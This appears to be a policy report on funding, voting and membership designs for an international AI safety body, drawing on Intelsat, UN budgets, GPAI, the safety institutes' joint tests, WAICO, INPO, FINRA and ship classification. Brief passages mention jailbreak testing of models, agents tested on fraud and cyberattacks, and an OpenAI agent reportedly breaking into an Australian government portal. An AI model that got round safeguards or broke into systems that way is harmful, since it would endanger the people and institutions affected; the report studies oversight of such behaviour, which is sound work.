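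By 2001 Intelsat had 148 member countries. That July it transferred its satellites and money to a private company, as its members had decided and a US law of 2000 required. A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to protect countries that might otherwise lose satellite service. In 2007 ITSO's members approved a treaty amendment to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies they regarded as a common heritage, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026).

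The public duty and the money thus ended up in different organisations. An AI body that paid for its safety work from commercial income would face a serious risk of the same split, because later members could sell the business and leave the safety work with little money.

### An Intelsat for AI

The Forethought report of 2025 proposes Intelsat as a template for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that Intelsat is a closer match than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would mainly be a commercial technology. The United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but it gained more by sharing. Sharing won it goodwill in developing countries, and it needed other governments to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

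Forethought's first practical lesson is to start with a few allies, since the interim agreements were signed only two years after the American law. Its second is to postpone the hardest disputes. The United States accepted that it would lose influence in the permanent agreements in return for control over the first decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. Forethought does not claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, and it leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement open.

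Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a tentative draft of many of these details. Nine countries would found the project: the Five Eyes, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, half split equally and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding member could shut the centres down.

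A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States, with its 52 per cent share, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then meet the two-thirds vote threshold alone, and only the need for five other founders would restrain it. To avoid this, the treaty would have to fix the American share of votes separately.

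Intelsat also had an advantage that an AGI project would lack, because nobody else could offer a global satellite service when it began, whereas several companies already sell advanced AI. Forethought accepts that governments were much more involved in satellites than they have been in AI, and that military uses matter more for AI. The bargain over timing is the weakest part of the comparison. A country that controlled the first AGI might become too powerful for its partners to hold it to a promise to renegotiate, an advantage the satellite network never gave the United States.

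*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that one or more companies with shareholders in many countries develop AGI, under rules set by a government and perhaps by additional international agreements. The paper claims that this would be more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. However, shareholders would have a financial interest in fast development, so governments would still have to set the safety rules.

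An organisation that only tests models would earn much less than a satellite network or an AGI project. It could borrow Intelsat's formula by charging countries according to how much AI work they host, but it would have no returns to pay them. Members would be paying for protection, as UN members do, so they would need reasons other than profit to invest.

### Consensus, equal votes and weighted votes

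The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote. A budget decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, but members adopt most budgets by consensus, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site. The large contributors have good reason to prefer consensus. If all 193 members voted, 129 votes would pass a budget, and the 129 members that pay least contribute about 1.7 per cent of it between them. In principle they could impose spending on the 64 that pay the rest.

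Consensus protects the large contributors, but it also lets any other member delay a decision or demand a concession for dropping its objection. This does little harm when members are agreeing on a long-term research plan. Consensus would be a poor way to decide whether to send inspectors to a laboratory, because the country under suspicion could veto the inspection.

Weighted votes reassure the members that pay most and may be the only terms on which the leading AI countries would join, but they also make it easy for those countries to protect their own companies. Satellite users risked little by giving the heaviest user the most votes, because they all wanted the network to work. In an AI organisation, however, a country with most of the world's AI developers would be voting on checks that applied mainly to itself.

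A double majority is a compromise. The Montreal Protocol requires a majority of richer countries and a majority of poorer countries to adopt adjustments, and Forethought's draft counts founders as well as shares. An AI organisation could require its budget to be approved by most members, with those in favour providing at least two-thirds of contributions. The director could decide to publish test results without a vote.

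### Splitting $400 million among five members

A hypothetical AI safety organisation has a yearly budget of $400 million and five members: the United States, China, the EU, Britain and India. The EU counts as one member and pays the combined rate of its 27 states.

The first formula scales the UN rates for these five, which total 69.32 per cent, up to 100. The second divides the bill in proportion to computing power. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They give no separate figures for Britain and India, so the example splits the remaining 5 per cent equally between the two, which is generous because it leaves nothing for the rest of the world.

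| Member | Share by UN rates | Payment | Share by computing power | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.7% | $126.9 million | 75% | $300 million |
| China | 28.9% | $115.4 million | 15% | $60 million |
| EU | 32.1% | $128.2 million | 5% | $20 million |
| Britain | 5.8% | $23.0 million | 2.5% | $10 million |
| India | 1.6% | $6.4 million | 2.5% | $10 million |

The payments in the first formula add up to slightly less than $400 million because of rounding. The formula also leaves out the UN's 22 per cent ceiling on any one member's share. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, scales up the UN rates for its 173 members in a similar way and then applies the ceiling again. With only five members, that ceiling would make the United States, China, the EU and Britain each pay 22 per cent. India would pay the remaining 12 per cent, and its bill would rise from $6.4 million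 to $48 million. A small organisation would need a higher ceiling, perhaps a third of the budget.

Now suppose that a decision needs a two-thirds majority and all five members vote.

| Voting rule | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|
| One vote each | Any two members |
| Votes in proportion to UN rates | Any two of the United States, China and the EU; any one of those three together with Britain; the EU together with India |
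| Votes in proportion to computing power | The United States alone |
| Votes by computing power, with a 40 per cent cap and at least four members in favour | The United States alone, or any two of the others |
| Consensus | Any member |

If votes were allocated by UN assessment rates, the United States and India together would fall about 0.001 percentage points short of a blocking third. A small change in exchange rates could put them over the threshold, which is a good reason to calculate the likely results for a few years before agreeing to a formula.

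Neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone under that rule. The United States, the EU and Britain could outvote China with 69.5 per cent, and China, the EU and Britain could just outvote the United States. Both the United States and China would probably refuse to join on those terms. Allocating votes by computing power would satisfy the United States, which could pass anything with 75 per cent of the votes, but the other members would have no influence over decisions.

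The cap in the fourth row moves 35 points from the United States to the other members, 8.75 points each. The United States keeps its veto but needs three partners to pass anything. The example leaves out Intelsat's alternative rule, under which a decision passes with the support of all but three governors, because on a board of five it would let any two members pass any decision.

Payments and votes do not have to follow the same formula. Charging countries by computing power makes some sense because those with more AI development create more of the organisation's work, but one government would then provide three-quarters of the money. The rates the UN uses to charge its members would spread the cost much more evenly. Equal votes would suit both rivals only if the treaty also gave each of them a veto on a short list of subjects, which should not include inspections.

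### Computing power and staff as payment

Members could pay part of their bill in computing time. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running all year supply 8.76 million chip-hours, worth about $17.5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. ITER's method of fixing the value in advance would work badly, because the price would fall as newer chips appeared and a government could be tempted to deliver old machines at their old value. The organisation could instead reset the price every year, as Intelsat did with its shares. If the price fell to $1.50, the same chip-hours would be worth about $13.1 million, and the government would have to supply more or pay the rest in cash.

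A government that hosts the computers used for a test may be able to watch the test or switch it off. Computers contributed by governments would suit routine work, such as repeating published tests. For tests on unreleased models, the organisation should buy and run its own computers, as Intelsat owned its satellites.

Seconded staff are people a government lends to the organisation but continues to employ. They could arrive within weeks, while a new organisation might need a year or more to recruit its own experts. Governments could count seconded staff towards their bill at a fixed credit per person. Under the UN rates, Britain would owe $23 million. It could send 20 evaluators, credited at $300,000 each, supply four million chip-hours, credited at $2 each, and pay the remaining $9 million in cash.

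The organisation would still need a minimum cash contribution from every member. Otherwise, members might send five teams of cybersecurity experts and no biologists, and the organisation would have no money to hire any. It would also need permanent staff in its most sensitive posts, since seconded experts depend on their governments for their next job and those governments can recall them. A government could not offer a company's model as part of its contribution, because it does not own the model.

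### Late, tied and withdrawn money

UN members have a legal duty to pay their assessments, but some pay late or not at all. In the resolution that set the current scale of assessments, the General Assembly urged members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions" and invited those in arrears to submit multi-year payment plans. A member loses its General Assembly vote under the UN Charter once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, although the Assembly can make exceptions.

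Two years is a long time for a small organisation to wait for payment. Under the UN rates in the example, the United States could owe almost $254 million, more than half the organisation's annual budget, before it lost its vote. Intelsat was stricter. It charged interest on late capital payments, and its Board had to impose sanctions on users whose charges were three months overdue. An AI organisation could suspend a late payer's vote and stop sending it detailed test results. But it should keep sending incident warnings, because an attack on the late payer can easily spread to members that have paid.

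Earmarked contributions are voluntary payments that the donor ties to a particular purpose, such as the project payments to the UN climate secretariat. They can support useful work that the members as a whole would not fund, but they also let donors decide what gets done. If most of an AI organisation's money came this way, it might have plenty for reliability research but nothing for checking the largest donors' own companies.

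Under Intelsat's rules, members that wanted separate satellites had to cover the full direct cost and a fair part of the organisation's general expenses, unless all the other members agreed to share the cost. An AI organisation could accept earmarked projects on the same terms and pay for all inspections from its core budget.

The greatest financial danger is the departure of a large member. The US decision to leave the climate convention and the IPCC shows how quickly a change of government can lead a founding member to withdraw. If the United States left the five-member organisation and the others kept the budget at $400 million, China's bill would rise from about $115 million to $169 million, and the EU's from $128 million to $188 million. If they refused to pay more, the budget would fall to $273 million.

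A long notice period for withdrawal would help. When Taiwan's government left Intelsat in 1976, its withdrawal took effect three months after the organisation's host government received the notice. An AI treaty could require two years' notice and continued payment in the meantime, although nobody could force the departing member to pay. A reserve fund would be safer. If the organisation saved 8 per cent of its budget each year, it would have $128 million after four years, enough to replace its largest member's payment for one year while the others negotiated a new scale of contributions.

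## What do the AI bodies founded so far show?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments started in 2020 with 15 members, had no dependable budget. In 2024 it began to merge into the AI work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Governments have since founded a network for joint testing and a treaty organisation in Shanghai, and have opened talks in several other places. Each of these efforts is a trial of one or more templates.

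### A climate panel run from two cities

France and Canada wanted to create an AI counterpart to the IPCC, called the International Panel on AI. Every G7 country except the United States supported them. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, the United States changed its mind and joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The founders dropped the word "panel" because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. They put the secretariat at the OECD, as the United States preferred.

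Two national centres, in Montreal and Paris, ran the expert working groups of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), so Canada and France oversaw nearly all the substantive work and other members felt little ownership of it. GPAI copied the IPCC's expert panel but not its elected bureau, through which all member governments have a stake in the result.

The two centres also made it harder to raise money, because governments find it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belongs to another government. GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff kept leaving, and the work lost momentum. Brookings recommends that any new body plan on at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is a few times what the Biological Weapons Convention costs its members, so it would pay for a decent secretariat but not for much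 testing of AI models.

GPAI's members also disagreed about its purpose. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Meanwhile the OECD's own experts produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and started work on tracking incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect moved towards the OECD.

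GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years. Its merger with the OECD brought the total to 44 countries and gave it access to the OECD's budget, which combines regular dues with voluntary payments for particular projects. Brookings expected this to solve all the main problems, but it published its analysis only two months after the OECD announced the merger. GPAI's history is good evidence about how to set up an office, but it offers little evidence about enforcement because GPAI never tested a frontier model or tried to hold a member to a rule.

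### Three rounds of joint tests

The national AI safety institutes started with a much narrower task. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has no treaty or director. An institute can skip any round of tests, and its government can change its mandate without asking the other members.

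Two governments soon changed the focus of their institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the members' joint work on how to measure AI models.

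They completed three joint tests in the first year.

| Round | Models | Tasks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers to questions about a given text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages | Safeguards vary by language and type of harm |
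| Mid-2025 | A mixture of open and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need to read an agent's steps as well as its result |

The second round of joint testing is the best argument for a network, because few national institutes could find qualified people for ten languages on their own. Singapore led the round, and the languages included Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu as well as English and Mandarin. The institutes translated harmful requests about subjects such as violent crime and privacy, and also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A second AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. The grading model was less reliable in some languages than in others, so the institutes could not rely on it alone.

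In the third round, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The institutes cared more about the method than about the scores. An agent that fails to carry out a fraud may have refused, or it may have failed to navigate the software. The result looks the same in both cases, but only the first agent is safe, because a more capable successor to the second might succeed.

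Anyone could download the models tested in the first two rounds, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. The network has therefore shown that ten governments can agree on a test, but not that they can all get access to an unreleased model. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models together, but under their own arrangements with the developers. The United States helped to lead the first round, but the published participant lists for the next two include the other nine members and not the United States. A network without a treaty can usefully carry on when a member loses interest, but here the absent member had the most authority over frontier developers.

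### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

China is not a member of the institutes' network. In July 2025 it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

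Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Qianlong, a Beijing news site, names eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so.

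The plans for WAICO are mostly about spreading AI. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, lists three areas of work:

- **Building capacity:** training, technical cooperation and joint research, with developing countries as the priority.
- **Matching supply and demand:** helping members to combine their resources, use AI in their industries and build open-source software together.
- **Supporting the UN:** carrying out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of 2024, and working towards what China considers a fairer system of global governance.

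The agreement also has provisions on organs, decision-making and membership. Yicai's summary gives no voting rule or formula for contributions, but it mentions a commitment by members to sovereign equality, which would fit a system of one vote each. Equal votes might not stop China from running most of the work, as France and Canada did at GPAI. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has far more advanced AI than any other founding member.

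According to Yicai, WAICO membership will place no "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development and will not affect its cooperation with others. This helps to explain why so many governments signed within a few weeks. WAICO offers access to technology, as the nuclear bargain did, but requires very little in return. Members might later accept safety duties to keep the benefits, but any government that joined because there were no constraints could fairly object to new ones.

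WAICO shows that governments will still sign a treaty to found a formal organisation. Signing is easier than ratifying, however. Four months later, China was the only one of the 38 founding members to have ratified the treaty.

### What Finland and Norway asked for

The Finnish–Norwegian call of September 2026 is much more concerned with safety, but it founds nothing. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

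1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
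3. UN members should explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, which is odd, because only governments can make testing mandatory for a company's competitors, and the call contains no explicit request for such a law. "Enable verification" is also vague. It could mean international inspectors or a common method that national institutes apply themselves. The vagueness may have made it easier for 22 leaders to sign.

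The call does not define any thresholds either, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The institutes' experience suggests that defining them will be difficult. Suppose governments agree to meet when a model can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a model has a one-in-five chance of completing each task on any single try, independent of its other tries. An institute that allows one try per task would record a score of about 20 per cent, while one that allows ten tries and counts a task as complete if any of them works would record about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The same model would then be below the threshold in one country and above it in another.

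A threshold has to come with a test method that specifies how many tries the model gets and which tools it may use. Governments would also need to decide who runs the test. If only the developer's home country can run it, that country effectively decides whether the other governments meet. The institution would need the right to repeat the test, or at least to see the full records.

Half of the network's founding members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore) had a leader among the call's first signatories. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement, so at least one government sees no conflict between a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation and a new institution for oversight.

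Critics on the other side consider the call too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that companies will carry on as before during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he urges the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws on AI and computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right that they could act faster than a new institution. But most of the countries that signed have neither the EU's market nor any authority over an American company, so his plan would leave them dependent on the EU and the United States.

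### Talks at the UN, in Washington and in Bridgetown

The UN already has a forum for all its members, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Its first meeting, in July 2026, attracted thousands of participants and about 1,600 written contributions, which the organisers grouped under four themes (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*).

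The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that it deliver a "roadmap" with a common framework for testing frontier models, including shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. Such a roadmap would have supplied much of what the Finnish–Norwegian call lacks. When the call appeared two months after the meeting, its signatories were still asking for common standards.

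On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's mandate. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) contrasts the UN's universal processes with the "narrow" deal on AI incidents that the United States made with China the same week.

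After a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

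This channel is the only one of the new arrangements that commits both leading AI powers to a specific safety task. It also shows that the United States will exchange information with its main rival but does not want a body in which other states have a say over American AI. The drawback is that the channel does not help other countries. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, for example, and the channel would not require either government to notify Australia of a similar breach today.

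The Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados hosted in November 2026, tried to involve all the other countries. It ended with a call for UN members to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. Secretary-General Guterres used the summit to appeal for a framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to press for it.

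In a video message to Bridgetown, President Macron made the firmer proposal that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a French initiative, before they can sell in a market. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. His proposal resembles Trager and colleagues' plan to use trade as a sanction, but it would apply to companies instead of countries. It would work only if large markets joined, since a developer could ignore a few small ones.

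### One body or many?

Brookings argues that overlapping bodies are a strength. Political scientists call a set of institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge, a regime complex. Small groups of like-minded countries can move quickly, and others can adopt the results. For example, G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD's AI principles of 2019, and the G20 based its own principles on them. Brookings also argues that a network is harder for any one interest to capture. It would like the UN to convene the existing groups and, if an organisation is needed, to adapt one that has already done good work.

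Events since 2024 mostly support the first part of this argument. The institutes kept testing without the United States, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel while they disagreed about the UN. If one organisation had been responsible for both the testing and the channel, that disagreement might well have stopped both.

The drawback is that many countries do not take part. A 2024 UN report, cited by UN News (2025), found that 118 countries belonged to none of the main recent international AI initiatives, while only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. The remaining 68 of the UN's 193 members belonged to some. WAICO and the UN Dialogue have changed participation since then, but neither gives a poor country what it would need to examine an American or Chinese model itself.

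Writing in IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff argues for a single AI body. At the Security Council meeting, many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies, which she sees as a sign that nobody is in charge. She wants governments to decide what the body must do and then give it enough money and expertise. It would have compulsory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and its own technical staff.

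She points out that governments can act quickly when they want to. They created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shock of the 1970s, and FATF in 1989. Both are good examples of speed but weaker precedents for a single global body, because small groups of mostly rich countries founded them outside the UN, each to do one job. They support Brookings's preference for starting with a small group at least as well as they support a global body.

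Her most useful suggestion is to borrow a voting rule from the OECD's convention against bribery. Experts who monitor the convention write a report on each country, and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", meaning that everyone except the country under review must agree. An AI organisation could use this rule for reports on how well a government supervises its developers. It would keep most of the reassurance of consensus without letting a government block the report on itself. The convention also lets countries use different laws as long as the results are comparable, which might suit governments that will never copy the EU's AI Act.

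She also raises a practical problem that most designs overlook. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, works well because its members send officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate companies. One government might send a diplomat, another a computer scientist from its AI institute and a third a trade official. They could discuss principles, but few could enforce a decision at home. A single body would not fix this, because each government has to create an office with enforcement powers first.

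Which countries stay out matters more than how many bodies exist. The United States has rejected global governance in principle, so a better-designed UN agency would probably not win it over. China did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call at its launch, but President Stubb hopes that China and the United States will come to see guardrails as in their interest, according to DCNews. Britain and France did not sign at first either, although Britain coordinates the institutes' network on AI and France took the subject to the Security Council. Støre hopes that Britain will take up the subject during its coming presidency of the G20, where the United States and China both have seats.

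The overlap does the most harm in incident reporting. The OECD tracks incidents, the United States and China have their own channel, and the Finnish–Norwegian call proposes shared reports as well. Governments could keep all of these and have one small secretariat forward every notice, so that a country outside both the OECD and the US–China channel would at least hear about an attack on its own computers.

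## How do existing bodies bring private companies in?

An incident notice has to start with the company whose model caused the incident, but nearly all the members of the bodies described so far are governments. Chemical weapons inspectors enter private factories under national laws, and Intelsat had a private company, Comsat, among its investors. Companies are more involved in nuclear power, stockbroking and shipping. In each industry, they pay an organisation to check their work, and someone outside the industry imposes consequences if they ignore its findings.

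### Peer review among nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The owners of America's other reactors realised that a second accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and by December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. US law also makes all reactor owners share any accident costs above the plant's own liability insurance, with each owner contributing up to about $158 million per reactor at the 2023 rate.

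INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, some on loan from other operators, spends two weeks watching crews and checking their work against INPO's standards, which are often stricter than the law. The team then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the report and the grade from the public, but the chief executives have learned one another's grades at a yearly meeting, where an executive with a poor grade faces colleagues whose businesses his plant endangers.

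Insurance adds to the pressure. The operators jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require each plant to carry about $1 billion of such insurance, so a company that left INPO could have trouble keeping its licence.

Pressure from other executives was not always enough without action by the regulator. In the mid-1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the way Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant, but the company did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing report, and early in 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired early.

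American plants became safer by the usual measures. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the early 2000s the average was below one. Reactors also ran much more of the time. INPO's contribution is hard to separate out because it covered every plant from the start, so there are no similar plants without it to compare. The NRC also introduced many new rules after 1979, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded owners whose plants ran reliably.

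Reviewers have also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

Managers can talk more openly to INPO's reviewers because the reviews are confidential. In 1992 a US appeals court helped preserve this confidentiality by letting the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. However, the public cannot tell which plants have poor grades. Most of INPO's founders were regional monopolies, so they could also teach other companies better methods without losing customers.

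The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to the rest of the world in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor is a member, including those in Russia and China. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima plant in 2011. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how crews ran their plants and paid little attention to whether a plant's design could survive such an event. Afterwards WANO added emergency planning and some design questions to its reviews, and set out to review each plant every four years instead of about every six.

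WANO has no worldwide regulator to back it, and its members don't all rely on a single insurer. A bad review therefore has less effect in a country with a weak nuclear regulator, which is where reviewers are most likely to find serious problems. An international association of AI developers could probably agree on similar review visits, but their effect would also depend on each developer's national regulator.

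### Brokers under a public regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory body, an organisation through which an industry sets and polices its own rules, with or without government oversight. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Members pay FINRA's costs, and FINRA examines their records, tests their staff and fines them when they break its rules. It can also expel a firm, which effectively bars it from doing business with the public.

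FINRA can do this because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can take up a case itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains. This majority is less secure than it sounds, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

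Critics have long accused FINRA of being lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites a former head of enforcement who thought that some large brokerages found an occasional fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about 3 per cent of the company's revenue that year. FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. When it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 candidates in public records. SLCG has an interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that work on securities disputes, but that interest would not easily explain the gap.

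These complaints concern a body with compulsory membership, large fines and a federal agency that can overrule it. An AI body without those features would have even more trouble standing up to its largest members.

### Ships that owners pay to inspect

In 1760 insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to record the condition of ships. It became Lloyd's Register, the first classification society. These societies inspect ships and set technical rules for them, and shipowners now pay for the work. The main societies, which belong to the International Association of Classification Societies, cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage.

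A classification society first approves a ship's design and checks its construction. If the ship meets the society's rules, the society "classes" it. Surveyors then inspect the ship every year, and much more thoroughly every five years. When they find a fault, they give the owner a deadline to repair it, and the society can suspend or withdraw the ship's class if the owner misses the deadline.

Governments also rely on classification societies. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is legally responsible for its safety, but some of the largest registers belong to countries with few inspectors. These countries authorise classification societies to inspect ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf, so a surveyor may be acting for a government while being paid by the shipowner.

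A shipowner who dislikes one classification society's findings can look for a more lenient society. The tanker *Erika* moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. It broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts held RINA partly responsible, in a case that lasted until 2012. The leading societies now pass a ship's records to the new society, and the owner normally has to complete overdue repairs before the move. The European Union can also fine a society or stop recognising it.

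Most of the daily pressure comes from ports, insurers and customers. A ship that loses its class usually loses its insurance and has trouble finding cargo. Officials in the countries a ship visits can board it and detain it if they find it unsafe, even if its certificates are in order. European countries and Canada publish rankings of flag states and classification societies based on these inspections, and use the rankings to decide which ships to check more often. An owner who chooses a lax society can therefore expect more delays in port.

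Port inspections make it acceptable for shipowners to pay their own inspectors, because port officials with no stake in the fee regularly recheck part of the work. A government could check private AI auditors the same way by retesting a sample of the models they approved, publishing how often each auditor missed something, and examining models more closely if their developers used the auditors with the worst records. However, the government would need access to the models, which is harder to get than access to a ship already at the dock.

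### A FINRA or an aviation agency for AI?

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers each proposed a regulator based on an existing body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans.

| Author | Template | Who would run it | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first; later, frontier models would have to pass its tests to enter the US market |
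| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Could block a model's release from the first day |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | IAEA | A US-led international forum | Could make access to frontier models and markets depend on certification |

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the scheme would work as follows:

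1. A standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not people can download it.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where the subject touches national security.
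4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months. At first it would consult developers about the tests, but eventually it would write them in secret so that developers could not prepare their models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Models below the threshold would be exempt, including those of most universities and small companies.

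Two details of Hassabis's proposal are weaker than some accounts suggest. Developers would share their models "up to 30 days before release", which makes 30 days the maximum, although Kahn reports it as the minimum. A developer could hand over a model three days before launch and still comply. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a "majority-independent board", but Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The board would have an independent majority if the body copied FINRA's rule on public governors.

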